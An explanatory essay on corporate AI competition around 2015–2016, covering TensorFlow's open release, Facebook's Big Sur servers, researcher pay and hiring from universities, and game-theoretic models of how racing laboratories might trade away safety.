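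Google also wanted its software to become the standard, and it had missed that chance once before. In the early 2000s it published research papers describing its systems for storing and processing huge amounts of data, but it did not release the code. Engineers at Yahoo used the papers to develop a free imitation called Hadoop. Other companies adopted Hadoop, and two start-ups built businesses on it. Reza Zadeh, a former Google employee whose start-up Matroid switched from Caffe to TensorFlow, told Clark that Google had learned from this.

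Google's TensorFlow quickly became popular. About 3,000 programmers bookmarked the project on GitHub on the first day, and 27,873 had done so by 13 July 2016. Torch, the most popular framework on GitHub in 2014, had less than a fifth as many. Bookmarking a project takes one click and does not show that a programmer used the software, but the gap was large. A popular framework also gets more tutorials, examples and people who can fix its faults.

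Some of Google's competitors avoided TensorFlow for this reason. Chintala said that if Google changed the software to suit itself, companies that depended on it would have to copy the code and maintain their own version at considerable expense. Clément Farabet of Twitter, another of Torch's developers, wanted it to remain "a strong counterpoint" to TensorFlow. Several companies asked Yoshua Bengio, whose group at the University of Montreal developed Theano, how they could support that framework instead. Bengio suggested to Google that it hand TensorFlow to a neutral organisation, but Google had no plans to do so, according to the Macau Daily Times.

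The companies were turning down free software because of who owned it, which is good evidence of rivalry but not of haste. They responded by putting money and people into other free software, which gave researchers outside the firms more tools to choose from.

Google's explanation was that researchers would exchange ideas faster through working code than through papers alone. The explanation was convenient for Google, but it was also true. Google's researchers could publish results obtained with DistBelief but rarely the code behind them, so others had to rebuild the experiments from the descriptions. Google could also expect outsiders to improve its software for free, and it already benefited from free software written by others. TensorFlow relies heavily on Eigen, a free mathematics library that Google's engineers extended for TensorFlow's needs. Willis warned that new projects often don't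 get the outside contributions their developers hope for, but TensorFlow's popularity gave it better prospects than most.

Hardware differs from software in that every copy costs money to make, and Facebook was open about wanting lower prices. Serkan Piantino, an engineering director in its AI laboratory, told reporters that designs often became standards once Facebook had published them, which made the equipment easier and cheaper for Facebook to buy later. Burt (2015), in *Facebook Open Sources Its 'Big Sur' AI Servers*, quotes him and reports that Facebook credited open designs with saving it more than $2 billion on data centres. If other companies order the same server, its manufacturers can spread their fixed costs over more units, and several of them can compete for Facebook's next order. The saving applies to every part of the server except the GPUs, for which Facebook depended on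 Nvidia like everyone else.

The remaining motive, making a complementary product cheaper, explains more of the pattern than any of these. Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. A company that sells one of them profits when the other is free. The business analyst Ben Thompson applied this to Google in *TensorFlow and Monetizing Intellectual Property*, published on Stratechery in the week of the release. Machine learning needs software, a great deal of data and the computers to process it. Software is hard to sell because anyone can copy it for nothing, but hardly anyone could copy Google's data or its data centres. Google made both more useful by giving away the software.

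Google gave up very little income by giving away TensorFlow, because it could not have charged much for a framework when good ones such as Torch, Theano and Caffe were already free and widely used. Their availability makes Thompson's argument stronger, though it casts doubt on his assumption that TensorFlow was far beyond what any other company could produce, which he admitted he was hardly qualified to judge.

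Google's plans for cloud computing fit this account. When Google released a version of TensorFlow that could run across many machines, Derek Murray (2016), in *Announcing TensorFlow 0.8*, described it as a "complement" to a new service on which customers paid to train and run TensorFlow models in Google's data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google Stakes Its Future on a Piece of Software* judged in 2017 that the software's popularity was helping Google in a cloud market worth roughly $40 billion a year. Google was still a distant third in that market.

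Amazon and Microsoft also rented out computers, so the same reasoning applied to them. Facebook did not, but it had even less to lose by giving away its server designs, because it sold advertising to reach its users and competitors could not use the designs to take those users away.

### What an outsider with the plans still lacked

TensorFlow already ran on graphics cards that anyone could buy. Outsiders had never been short of server designs, but they had difficulty paying for enough cards. InformationWeek's *Facebook Open Sources Its 'Big Sur' AI Server Designs* correctly noted that Google had not released the hardware TensorFlow ran on, but was wrong to claim that Facebook's designs solved the problem.

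Popular Science's *Facebook Open-Sources The Computers Behind Its Artificial Intelligence* quotes a test in which a single Nvidia K40 GPU trained on 256 images nearly five times as fast as two fast server processors. The M40 in Big Sur was faster still. But the large firms no longer trained their biggest networks on one GPU, or even on the eight in a Big Sur server. Baidu's Minwa had as many GPUs as 18 Big Sur servers. In April 2016 Google reported training Inception on 100 GPUs in less than 65 hours, 56 times as fast as on a single GPU. At that rate, one GPU would have needed about five months, and a Big Sur almost three weeks, even if its eight GPUs had shared the work perfectly.

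The price of such equipment can be estimated from Nvidia's eight-GPU server, the DGX-1, which went on sale in April 2016 for $129,000. Eighteen of them, enough to match Minwa's number of GPUs, would have cost about $2.3 million, excluding electricity and staff. Few university departments could spend that on one machine, but a laboratory with wealthy founders could. Facebook was spending more than $1 billion every three months on all its research and development.

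The buyer would also have had to keep buying new hardware to keep up. In 2017 Facebook published the plans for Big Sur's successor, Big Basin, which also used eight Nvidia GPUs. Facebook reported that Big Basin trained a standard image network almost twice as fast as Big Sur and could handle networks 30% larger. Anyone who had built a Big Sur from the public plans was well behind in little more than a year.

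Publishing code and hardware plans did not give outsiders the firms' data. Lukas Biewald, a former search engineer at Yahoo, made this point in *Google Open-Sourcing TensorFlow Shows AI’s Future Is Data* and predicted that companies would never open up their data. Outsiders also lacked Google's computers and its large team of experts, according to The Wall Street Journal's Alistair Barr, quoted in Electronic Design's *Google open-sources TensorFlow, leveraging wisdom of crowds*.

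Biewald's "never" was too strong. Yahoo soon released 13.5 terabytes of records of what people did on its sites, and in 2016 Google published links to 9 million images with labels in more than 6,000 categories. In *Issue 10* of his newsletter Import AI, Clark called the release a tiny percentage of Google's competitive advantage and pointed out that software had written the labels, so some were likely to be wrong. Google's researchers had a much larger internal collection of 100 million labelled images, about seven times the size of ImageNet, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean mentioned in March 2015 in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

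An outsider was still much better off with TensorFlow than without it. For example, OpenAI's founders had set it up as an alternative to Google, but its researchers did most of their work in TensorFlow in 2016, its first year. The Apache licence prevented Google from withdrawing the software later.

### Criticism, and open release since then

Gary Bradski, the president of the free computer-vision library OpenCV, asked in 2015 whether users would have a say in TensorFlow or whether Google would control the official version by decree. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West developed this kind of criticism much further in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They find that a few large companies control most of what it takes to build an AI system, including data, labour, frameworks and computing power. They accept that open systems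 are easier to inspect, reuse and build on, but argue that openness alone does not make the industry less concentrated. In their view, companies have often used the language of openness in ways that add to their power, and a company that runs a popular framework can shape how everyone else works.

The releases of 2015 mostly support them on computing power and data, since neither TensorFlow nor Big Sur gave outsiders more of either. The history of frameworks supports them less clearly. In 2017 Facebook released PyTorch, a successor to Torch that many researchers found easier to use, and within about three years it had overtaken Google's TensorFlow in published research. OpenAI switched to it in January 2020. Users could evidently leave a free standard fairly easily, although they left one platform firm's framework for another's. In 2022 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, handed PyTorch to a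 foundation with several corporate members, much as Bengio had once proposed for TensorFlow.

By 2023 the valuable product was the trained model itself, whose weights took millions of dollars of computing to produce. That year Meta began giving away the weights of its Llama language models, though not the training data. The Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. This condition was aimed at Meta's largest competitors, and the Apache licence would not have allowed it. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg defended the policy with the same commercial reasoning as in 2015, writing that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs.

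In 2026, TensorFlow, PyTorch and the Open Compute Project's designs are still free. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do not publish the weights of their most capable models, and the weights they do publish are mainly for smaller models.

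## How did the firms compete for researchers?

Few people in 2015 knew how to make a deep network learn, although anyone could download TensorFlow and anyone with money could buy Nvidia's cards. In May that year Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Elon Musk about founding a laboratory and guessed that they could hire many of the "top ~50" researchers. His message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public by Musk's lawsuit against Altman and by OpenAI. The guess shows that Altman thought a few dozen people would be enough to compete with Google.

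### Why so few people could do the work

Much of the skill lay in choices that published papers mentioned briefly or left out, such as how far to move each weight at every adjustment. The network with a single weight of 2 turned an input of 3 into 6 when the correct answer was 5. To adjust the weight, the software multiplies the slope it has calculated, 6, by a step size that the researcher picks, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weight falls to 1.94 and the squared error drops from 1 to about 0.67. With a step size of 0.2, the weight falls to 0.8, the output becomes 2.4 and the squared error rises to almost 7, and it keeps rising with each further adjustment.

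A bad step size is obvious in a network with one weight. In a network with 60 million weights, a training run took days, and a bad step size could look much like a programming error or a poor choice of layers, because the program learned badly instead of stopping with an error message. People mostly learned to tell these problems apart by working beside someone who already could, so a firm without such a person got little from a published method.

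Universities could not produce more researchers quickly. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who started after the ImageNet result of October 2012 would finish around 2017 or 2018. There were also few people to teach them. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) found that 84 North American universities had an average of only seven AI professors of any kind each.

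In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large computer clusters help but are less important. Sutskever was one of the people in demand, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI's need for compute also soon grew far beyond what his view suggests.

### What the firms were paying

On 21 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Greg Brockman asked Musk for advice on pay and listed what he had heard about other employers.

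| Employer | Annual pay | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | $250,000 in total | An offer that the candidate thought he could easily raise to $300,000 |
| Facebook | About $1.25 million | A spoken offer, never put in a letter |
| Facebook | $800,000 | One employee's pay, much of it in stock he did not yet fully own |
| Google | $765,000 | One employee's pay, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
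| Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock | Offers to several people |
| OpenAI | $175,000, then $275,000, plus shares in start-ups | Its founding team |

The figures for the other firms are hearsay from one competitor. Brockman probably got most of them from people he was trying to hire, who had good reason to mention their best offer. The figures also mix offers with existing pay, and the value of stock depends on when someone can sell it.

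Payroll records suggest the figures are plausible for a few of the highest-paid researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to the wages their employers reported. In industry, pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Between 2011 and 2021, men in industry averaged $158,000 and women $113,000, so most AI researchers did not get offers like those in Brockman's list.

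OpenAI's pay was higher than the salary alone suggests. Each member of the founding team would also receive 0.25% of every batch of start-ups that Y Combinator funded during their time at the laboratory. For later recruits, Brockman treated 0.12% as equivalent to a $125,000 bonus. He discounted the shares by 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell them, which makes a dollar received in eight years worth about 17 cents today. The shares would therefore have to sell for about $750,000 to match the bonus. By the same valuation, 0.25% was worth about $260,000. On paper, that brought a founding member's package to more than $500,000, well above the DeepMind offer but still below the Google and Facebook figures.

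### The counteroffers of 11 December 2015

OpenAI's founders planned to announce the laboratory on the afternoon of 11 December, during NIPS (now called NeurIPS), the main annual conference on neural networks. At 11:30 that morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in OpenAI the next day, to try to kill the laboratory. He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

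Musk first asked whether Sutskever had firmly agreed to join. At 12:15, a little over an hour before the announcement was due, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

Altman was passing on what someone had told him, and his emails don't establish that DeepMind made the offers. OpenAI's reaction is better documented. Within a day, it raised the founding team's salaries by 57% because it expected DeepMind to make them offers. Most of the team had not been working at DeepMind, so DeepMind would have been bidding for people who had just agreed to go elsewhere, much as the firms had bid for Hinton and his students in 2012. Both episodes fit the narrow definition of a corporate AI race, although DeepMind would have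 had good reason to want these researchers even without a new competitor.

### What a mission could buy

In his draft of OpenAI's announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, but he hoped the best researchers would care most about the lab's goal and structure. He thought the whole point of the release was to attract them. Brockman wanted OpenAI to present itself as a neutral group that would collaborate widely and talk about humanity winning instead of any one company.

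Freedom to publish was part of OpenAI's appeal, because researchers make their reputations through papers. But Google, Facebook and DeepMind also let their researchers publish, so this freedom gave OpenAI an advantage mainly over firms like Apple, which did not announce that its AI researchers could publish until December 2016. Brockman called Apple "a bit desperate" and doubted that anyone good was accepting its offers, despite the cash. If he was right, secrecy made it hard for an employer to hire good researchers, but he was judging a competitor.

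Independence was harder for the large firms to copy. A higher salary from Google would not reassure someone who worried about Google controlling a powerful technology. Independence seems to have mattered to OpenAI's founding team. Describing their mood on launch day, Altman reported people saying that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side.

Within weeks, OpenAI found that the appeal did not remove candidates' concerns about pay. One candidate was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Another said money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area. OpenAI may also have lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month, while Facebook paid the same and provided free housing. Musk responded that OpenAI should raise its offers and do whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. In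 2016 OpenAI paid one researcher more than $1.9 million, a figure Gofman and Jin quote from press reports.

A mission appeals most to people who already agree with it and can afford to earn less, and a laboratory hires those people first. A mission also helps competitors attract and keep researchers. Brockman had identified two leading scientists whom OpenAI still lacked, and he described one of them as a DeepMind loyalist.

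### How many people left the universities

To count the professors who left, Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for people who had held tenured or tenure-track posts in AI at North American universities. Of the 4,086 people they found, 211 had moved to a company or added a job at one between 2004 and 2018, including one in 2004 and 40 each in 2017 and 2018.

These departures were more varied than accounts centred on Google suggest. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the 211 professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, which is less than a quarter of the total. Another 62 founded start-ups, and 70 of the 211 kept a university post. The count of 211 is probably too low, because the LinkedIn sample covered an average of 71% of AI professors at the four universities checked. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. At universities that lost someone, the departing professors' share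 of all citations to the AI faculty rose from around 5% in 2005–2011 to almost 19% in 2018.

Gofman and Jin also found that nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI start-ups when their university had lost unusually many tenured AI professors (one standard deviation more than average) four to six years before they graduated. The start-ups they did found raised about 20% less early funding. Departures closer to graduation had no clear effect, which fits the idea that students missed the chance to learn from professors who had left before they arrived. An average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% fall means one fewer founder in about 30 years.

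Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the wider shift toward industry in a 2023 paper in the journal *Science*. Eastwood summarizes their main results in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school. About 70% of people with new doctorates in AI went into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier. The share of papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry produced 96% of the largest models, and its models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Ahmed and his co-authors used model size as a stand-in for computing power, which is a rough measure because teams can train networks of the same size for very different lengths of time.

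*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) examined the careers of 150,000 people and found a gentler change among computer scientists in general. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of those with doctorates who worked in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share at six large firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

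They also tested whether the firms used publications to choose whom to hire. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had similar scores. Having a first paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Firms were therefore finding people through the same open conferences that universities relied on.

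Observers who warned in 2015 of an exodus to industry were right about the direction, but data from Akcigit and colleagues show that most of the movement had yet to happen. In 2001, 48% of American AI researchers already worked in industry, and by 2019 68% did. The share of academic AI researchers moving to industry in a year rose from 2.2% in the early 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. That is a large increase, but even at the higher rate about 97 of every 100 did not move in a given year. Among researchers under 40, moves to large, long-established firms increased mainly after 2017. Part of that increase may come from the definition, because a firm had to be at least 20 years old to count as established, and Google reached that age only in 2018. If the definition explained all of the increase, moves to other firms would have fallen, but they held steady.

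### Uber and Carnegie Mellon

The best-known case of 2015 involved Uber, which was not a leader in deep learning. On 2 February, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) and Uber announced a partnership to develop self-driving cars, in which Uber would work with staff and students at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center. Uber then hired 40 people from the centre, which employed just over 100. Kell (2015), in *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet*, cites The Wall Street Journal's count of six principal investigators (the scientists who win and lead research grants) and 34 engineers. Reuters later counted four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians.

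The grants depended on the people who had left. The centre's projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year, but the university expected only $14 million for the year after the departures, according to *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune. More than a year after announcing their partnership, Uber and the university had not worked together on any projects.

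The damage did not last as long as the first reports suggested. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, told The Wall Street Journal of "a tough period of three weeks". Uber gave the university $5.5 million for robotics faculty and graduate research, and the university won four federal projects worth more than $11 million over three years. In March 2016 Moore said he was very happy with how things had ended. He had reason to reassure donors and applicants, but the centre also expected its income to recover to $17 million the following year.

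Claire Le Goues, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, objected to the attention the case received. In *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point* (2015), she criticised The New York Times for basing an argument on an event that the newspaper itself acknowledged was foreseeable and unusual. The centre did applied engineering, and its staff had already been considering private work. The case shows how quickly one company could empty a research group, but it is poor evidence about universities in general.

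### Did the hiring help the field?

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with those who moved between universities, so that both groups had shown they were willing to change jobs. Those who went to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained over six times as many patents, although their chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. Their pay rose 63% more than that of those who changed universities.

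Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six large firms meant about 1,050 fewer published AI papers a year and almost 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science. They treat this estimate cautiously because people may publish more than usual just before a firm hires them, which would exaggerate the fall afterwards. They also found that those who joined these firms produced more highly cited AI papers than before, and fewer in the rest of computer science. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of another publication database, instead reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after such a move. Both results could be true if a few researchers with large computers wrote very influential papers while the typical researcher's work became less influential.

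Thompson thinks the benefits are considerable. He told Eastwood that better industrial research "isn't something to vilify", because it brings cheaper and better products. The firms also gave universities tools they still use. In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers went to the firms partly for the data and computers, and some could not have done the same work at a university.

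Movement in both directions can also help. Boing Boing (2015) quotes The New York Times Magazine's point that researchers who return to universities bring back practical experience and contacts who can fund research. But about 70% of the researchers Akcigit and colleagues followed were still in industry five years after leaving academia. Ahmed worries that fewer academics remain to train the next generation, and that universities will then study whatever scores well on the firms' own tests.

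The benefits went mostly to people who wanted better tools and products. They did little for anyone worried about control, because a university without comparable models or staff cannot easily check what a firm has built. Thompson pointed out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another to compare it with, which takes resources that few universities have.

### Pay in 2025 and 2026

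*AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that by June 2025 technology companies were offering new AI PhDs high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries. A new graduate could therefore earn what Facebook and Google had paid established researchers in Brockman's list, though ten years of inflation account for some of the increase.

Offers to the best-known researchers were far larger. Altman said that month that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's executives called his claim misleading, and Altman, like Brockman in 2016, was describing a competitor's offers. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Such packages depend heavily on stock and on staying at the company. Akcigit and colleagues' payroll data end in 2021,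 so there is no comparable measurement for 2025 or 2026.

Economists disagree about why firms pay so much. Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown argue in a working paper that large firms sometimes hire leading AI researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals, even when there is little work for them. The International Center for Law & Economics responds in a commentary with Ronald Coase's complaint that economists turn to monopoly as an explanation whenever they see a business practice they don't understand. The rise in patents among researchers who join industry suggests that most of them are not idle, but a firm can benefit from a researcher's work and still pay extra to keep that person from a competitor.

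## Why might a race make AI less safe?

There is little evidence from 2015 and 2016 that rivalry made the large firms careless with their products. The fear that it would make them careless with more powerful systems rests mainly on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most later work on AI races cites a short model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper was written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute two years before OpenAI was founded, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

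### A race with one winner

In the model, n teams each try to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Whether that AI is safe depends only on the winner's safety level s. It works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

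In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds another team winning. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which later extended the model, gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a firm regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

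μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities typically differ by several points, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the only equilibrium is for all of them to abandon safety. In 2015, few people could train a deep network well, so skill probably mattered far more than any time a firm could save by skipping tests. That suggests μ was high and the race fairly safe, at least for the products of the time.

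### How much safety the leader gives up

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team leads the runner-up by a capability gap of Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to make up a gap of Δ, so it can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value it places on a rival's success. The runner-up therefore holds back when

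s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

If the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and both teams begin with full precautions, the runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. Winning this way is worth almost 0.8 to the runner-up, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader responds with a small cut, the runner-up cuts further, and so on until the leader's safety is down to 0.4. The runner-up could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, and letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to the runner-up, so it stops there. The leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster, an outcome worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the runner-up. Both teams would have done better if the leader had won with full precautions,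 which would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up.

The gap depends on chance, so the overall risk is an average over all possible gaps. With two teams and μ = 2, a gap of Δ has a probability density of 1 − Δ/2, so small gaps are more likely than large ones. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ for gaps below 1 and zero for larger gaps. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 5/12, or about 42%. The same calculation for five teams gives about 67%.

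Armstrong and colleagues plot these risks as curves and don't list the numbers, but their general formula gives the same results. When μ is at least as large as e, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The risk rises with the number of teams because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), which is two-thirds of a point with two teams and one-third with five. Lower enmity reduces the risk considerably. At an enmity of 0.5, it falls to 23% with two teams and 45% with five.

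### Whose enmity matters

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity and mention different levels only as a possible refinement. The following calculation is not in their paper.

The condition s ≤ Δ/e comes from the runner-up's choice alone, so e is the runner-up's enmity, and the leader's own enmity has no effect. Whenever the runner-up cuts its safety level, the leader can win again with a level about Δ higher than the runner-up's. This is safer than letting the runner-up win, so the leader prefers it even if it does not mind losing. With a gap of 0.2, a leader with an enmity of 1 and a runner-up with an enmity of 0.5 end up with a winning safety level of 0.4. If they swap enmities, the winning level falls to 0.2, because the leader, though less hostile itself, now faces a more hostile runner-up.

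With more than two teams, the leader has to stay ahead of all its rivals, so its safety level is the smallest ratio of gap to enmity among them. A runner-up that is 0.2 behind and has an enmity of 0.25 would allow the leader a safety level of 0.8. A team that is further behind, at 0.3, but has an enmity of 1 would force the leader's safety level down to 0.3.

If Google was the leader in 2015, its safety in this model would have depended heavily on its challengers' attitude and not at all on its own goodwill towards other laboratories. Musk, for example, was determined that Google's DeepMind should not beat OpenAI. A challenger with that attitude reduces the leader's safety more than an easygoing one would, provided it gets close enough to be a threat.

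Bova and colleagues studied windfall clauses as a way to reduce enmity. Firms that adopt one promise to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, so the winner gains less and the losers miss out on less. Suppose the firms in the example pledge half, and regard the donated money as only 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Firms have most to gain from joining when the competition is most dangerous. However, Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to avoid paying.

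### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed the case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se more than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

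If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so only weaker teams take risks. The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas when μ = 2 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 53.1% |
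| 5 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 71.7% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without any such information, it has to allow for the possibility that it would win without the cut. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.25, the chance of disaster is 73% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if they know both.

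Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams largely did not know their own capability. Organisations knew how much money and how many people they had, but not how hard it would be to build a powerful AI or which approach would work. Public contests such as ImageNet gave them a better idea of where they stood, at least on narrow tasks, and by the model's logic this made the race slightly more dangerous.

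Later models give less reason to favour secrecy. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that compete over a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on whether the states learn that they are evenly matched or far apart.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes it harder for two firms to restrain themselves, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a large lead before its rival reacts. In their model, firms can observe each other and change speed at any time, whereas teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once. Firms that release new products every few months fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better, so openness about capabilities is probably less harmful than the table suggests.

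### What one more laboratory would do

When every team knows all capabilities, adding a third team raises the risk from 41.7% to 53.1%, and adding a sixth raises it from 67.2% to 71.7%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the best way to influence the number of teams was to encourage them to merge, whereas OpenAI's founders added a team by starting a new laboratory.

However, in the model, a larger field can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The benefit is small, and the conditions are hard to recognise in practice.

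These averages assume that the newcomer's ability is drawn at random from the same range as everyone else's, but in practice a new laboratory usually starts behind. If all teams have the same enmity, a newcomer that ranks third or lower adds no risk, because the gap between the top two stays the same. It adds risk when it is good enough to be a close runner-up or a narrow leader, as OpenAI's founders hoped to be.

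The new laboratories also hired some of their researchers from the firms they wanted to catch up with. The model doesn't account for this, because each team's capability is independent of the others'. Suppose that, in the example with a gap of 0.2, a researcher moves from the leader to the runner-up, lowering the leader's capability by 0.05 and raising the runner-up's by the same amount. The gap shrinks to 0.1, and the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Sutskever's move from Google to OpenAI was a change of this kind, although nobody can quantify its effect.

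The founders could reply that their laboratory would be more careful than Google. The model can't be used to test that claim, because all its teams dislike disasters equally. But it does show that a careful team could take full precautions without risking defeat only if it had a large lead or its rivals didn't much mind losing to it. People who start a laboratory for the sake of safety therefore have a reason to make it race, at least until it is well ahead.

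Another possible reply is that other harms matter besides disaster. If a single firm's control of powerful AI would be bad for everyone else, then some of what counts as enmity in the model is sound judgement, and a somewhat higher risk of disaster might be worth accepting to prevent that control. The model measures only the chance of disaster, so it cannot be used to determine how much extra risk would be worth accepting.

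### Fragmentation and shared danger

By 2026, the firms were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

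Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

In this model, the case for a new laboratory is stronger if the laboratory can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and carefully, because they should then slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. But OpenAI had private backers in 2015, and its founders expected it to compete with Google, which would not have persuaded Google to slow down.

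Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why laboratories would race when a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the business of all. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Laboratories have two reasons to go fast: each considers only its own share of the common danger, and each is more likely to win a commercial prize if it arrives early. In the main version of the model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

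The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If a common rule made the three laboratories slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months instead of 18 to get through the dangerous period, and the probability would fall from 75% to 6%.

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at the speed in that scenario. If he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the probability to about 4%. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a common rule helps than to any particular level of risk.

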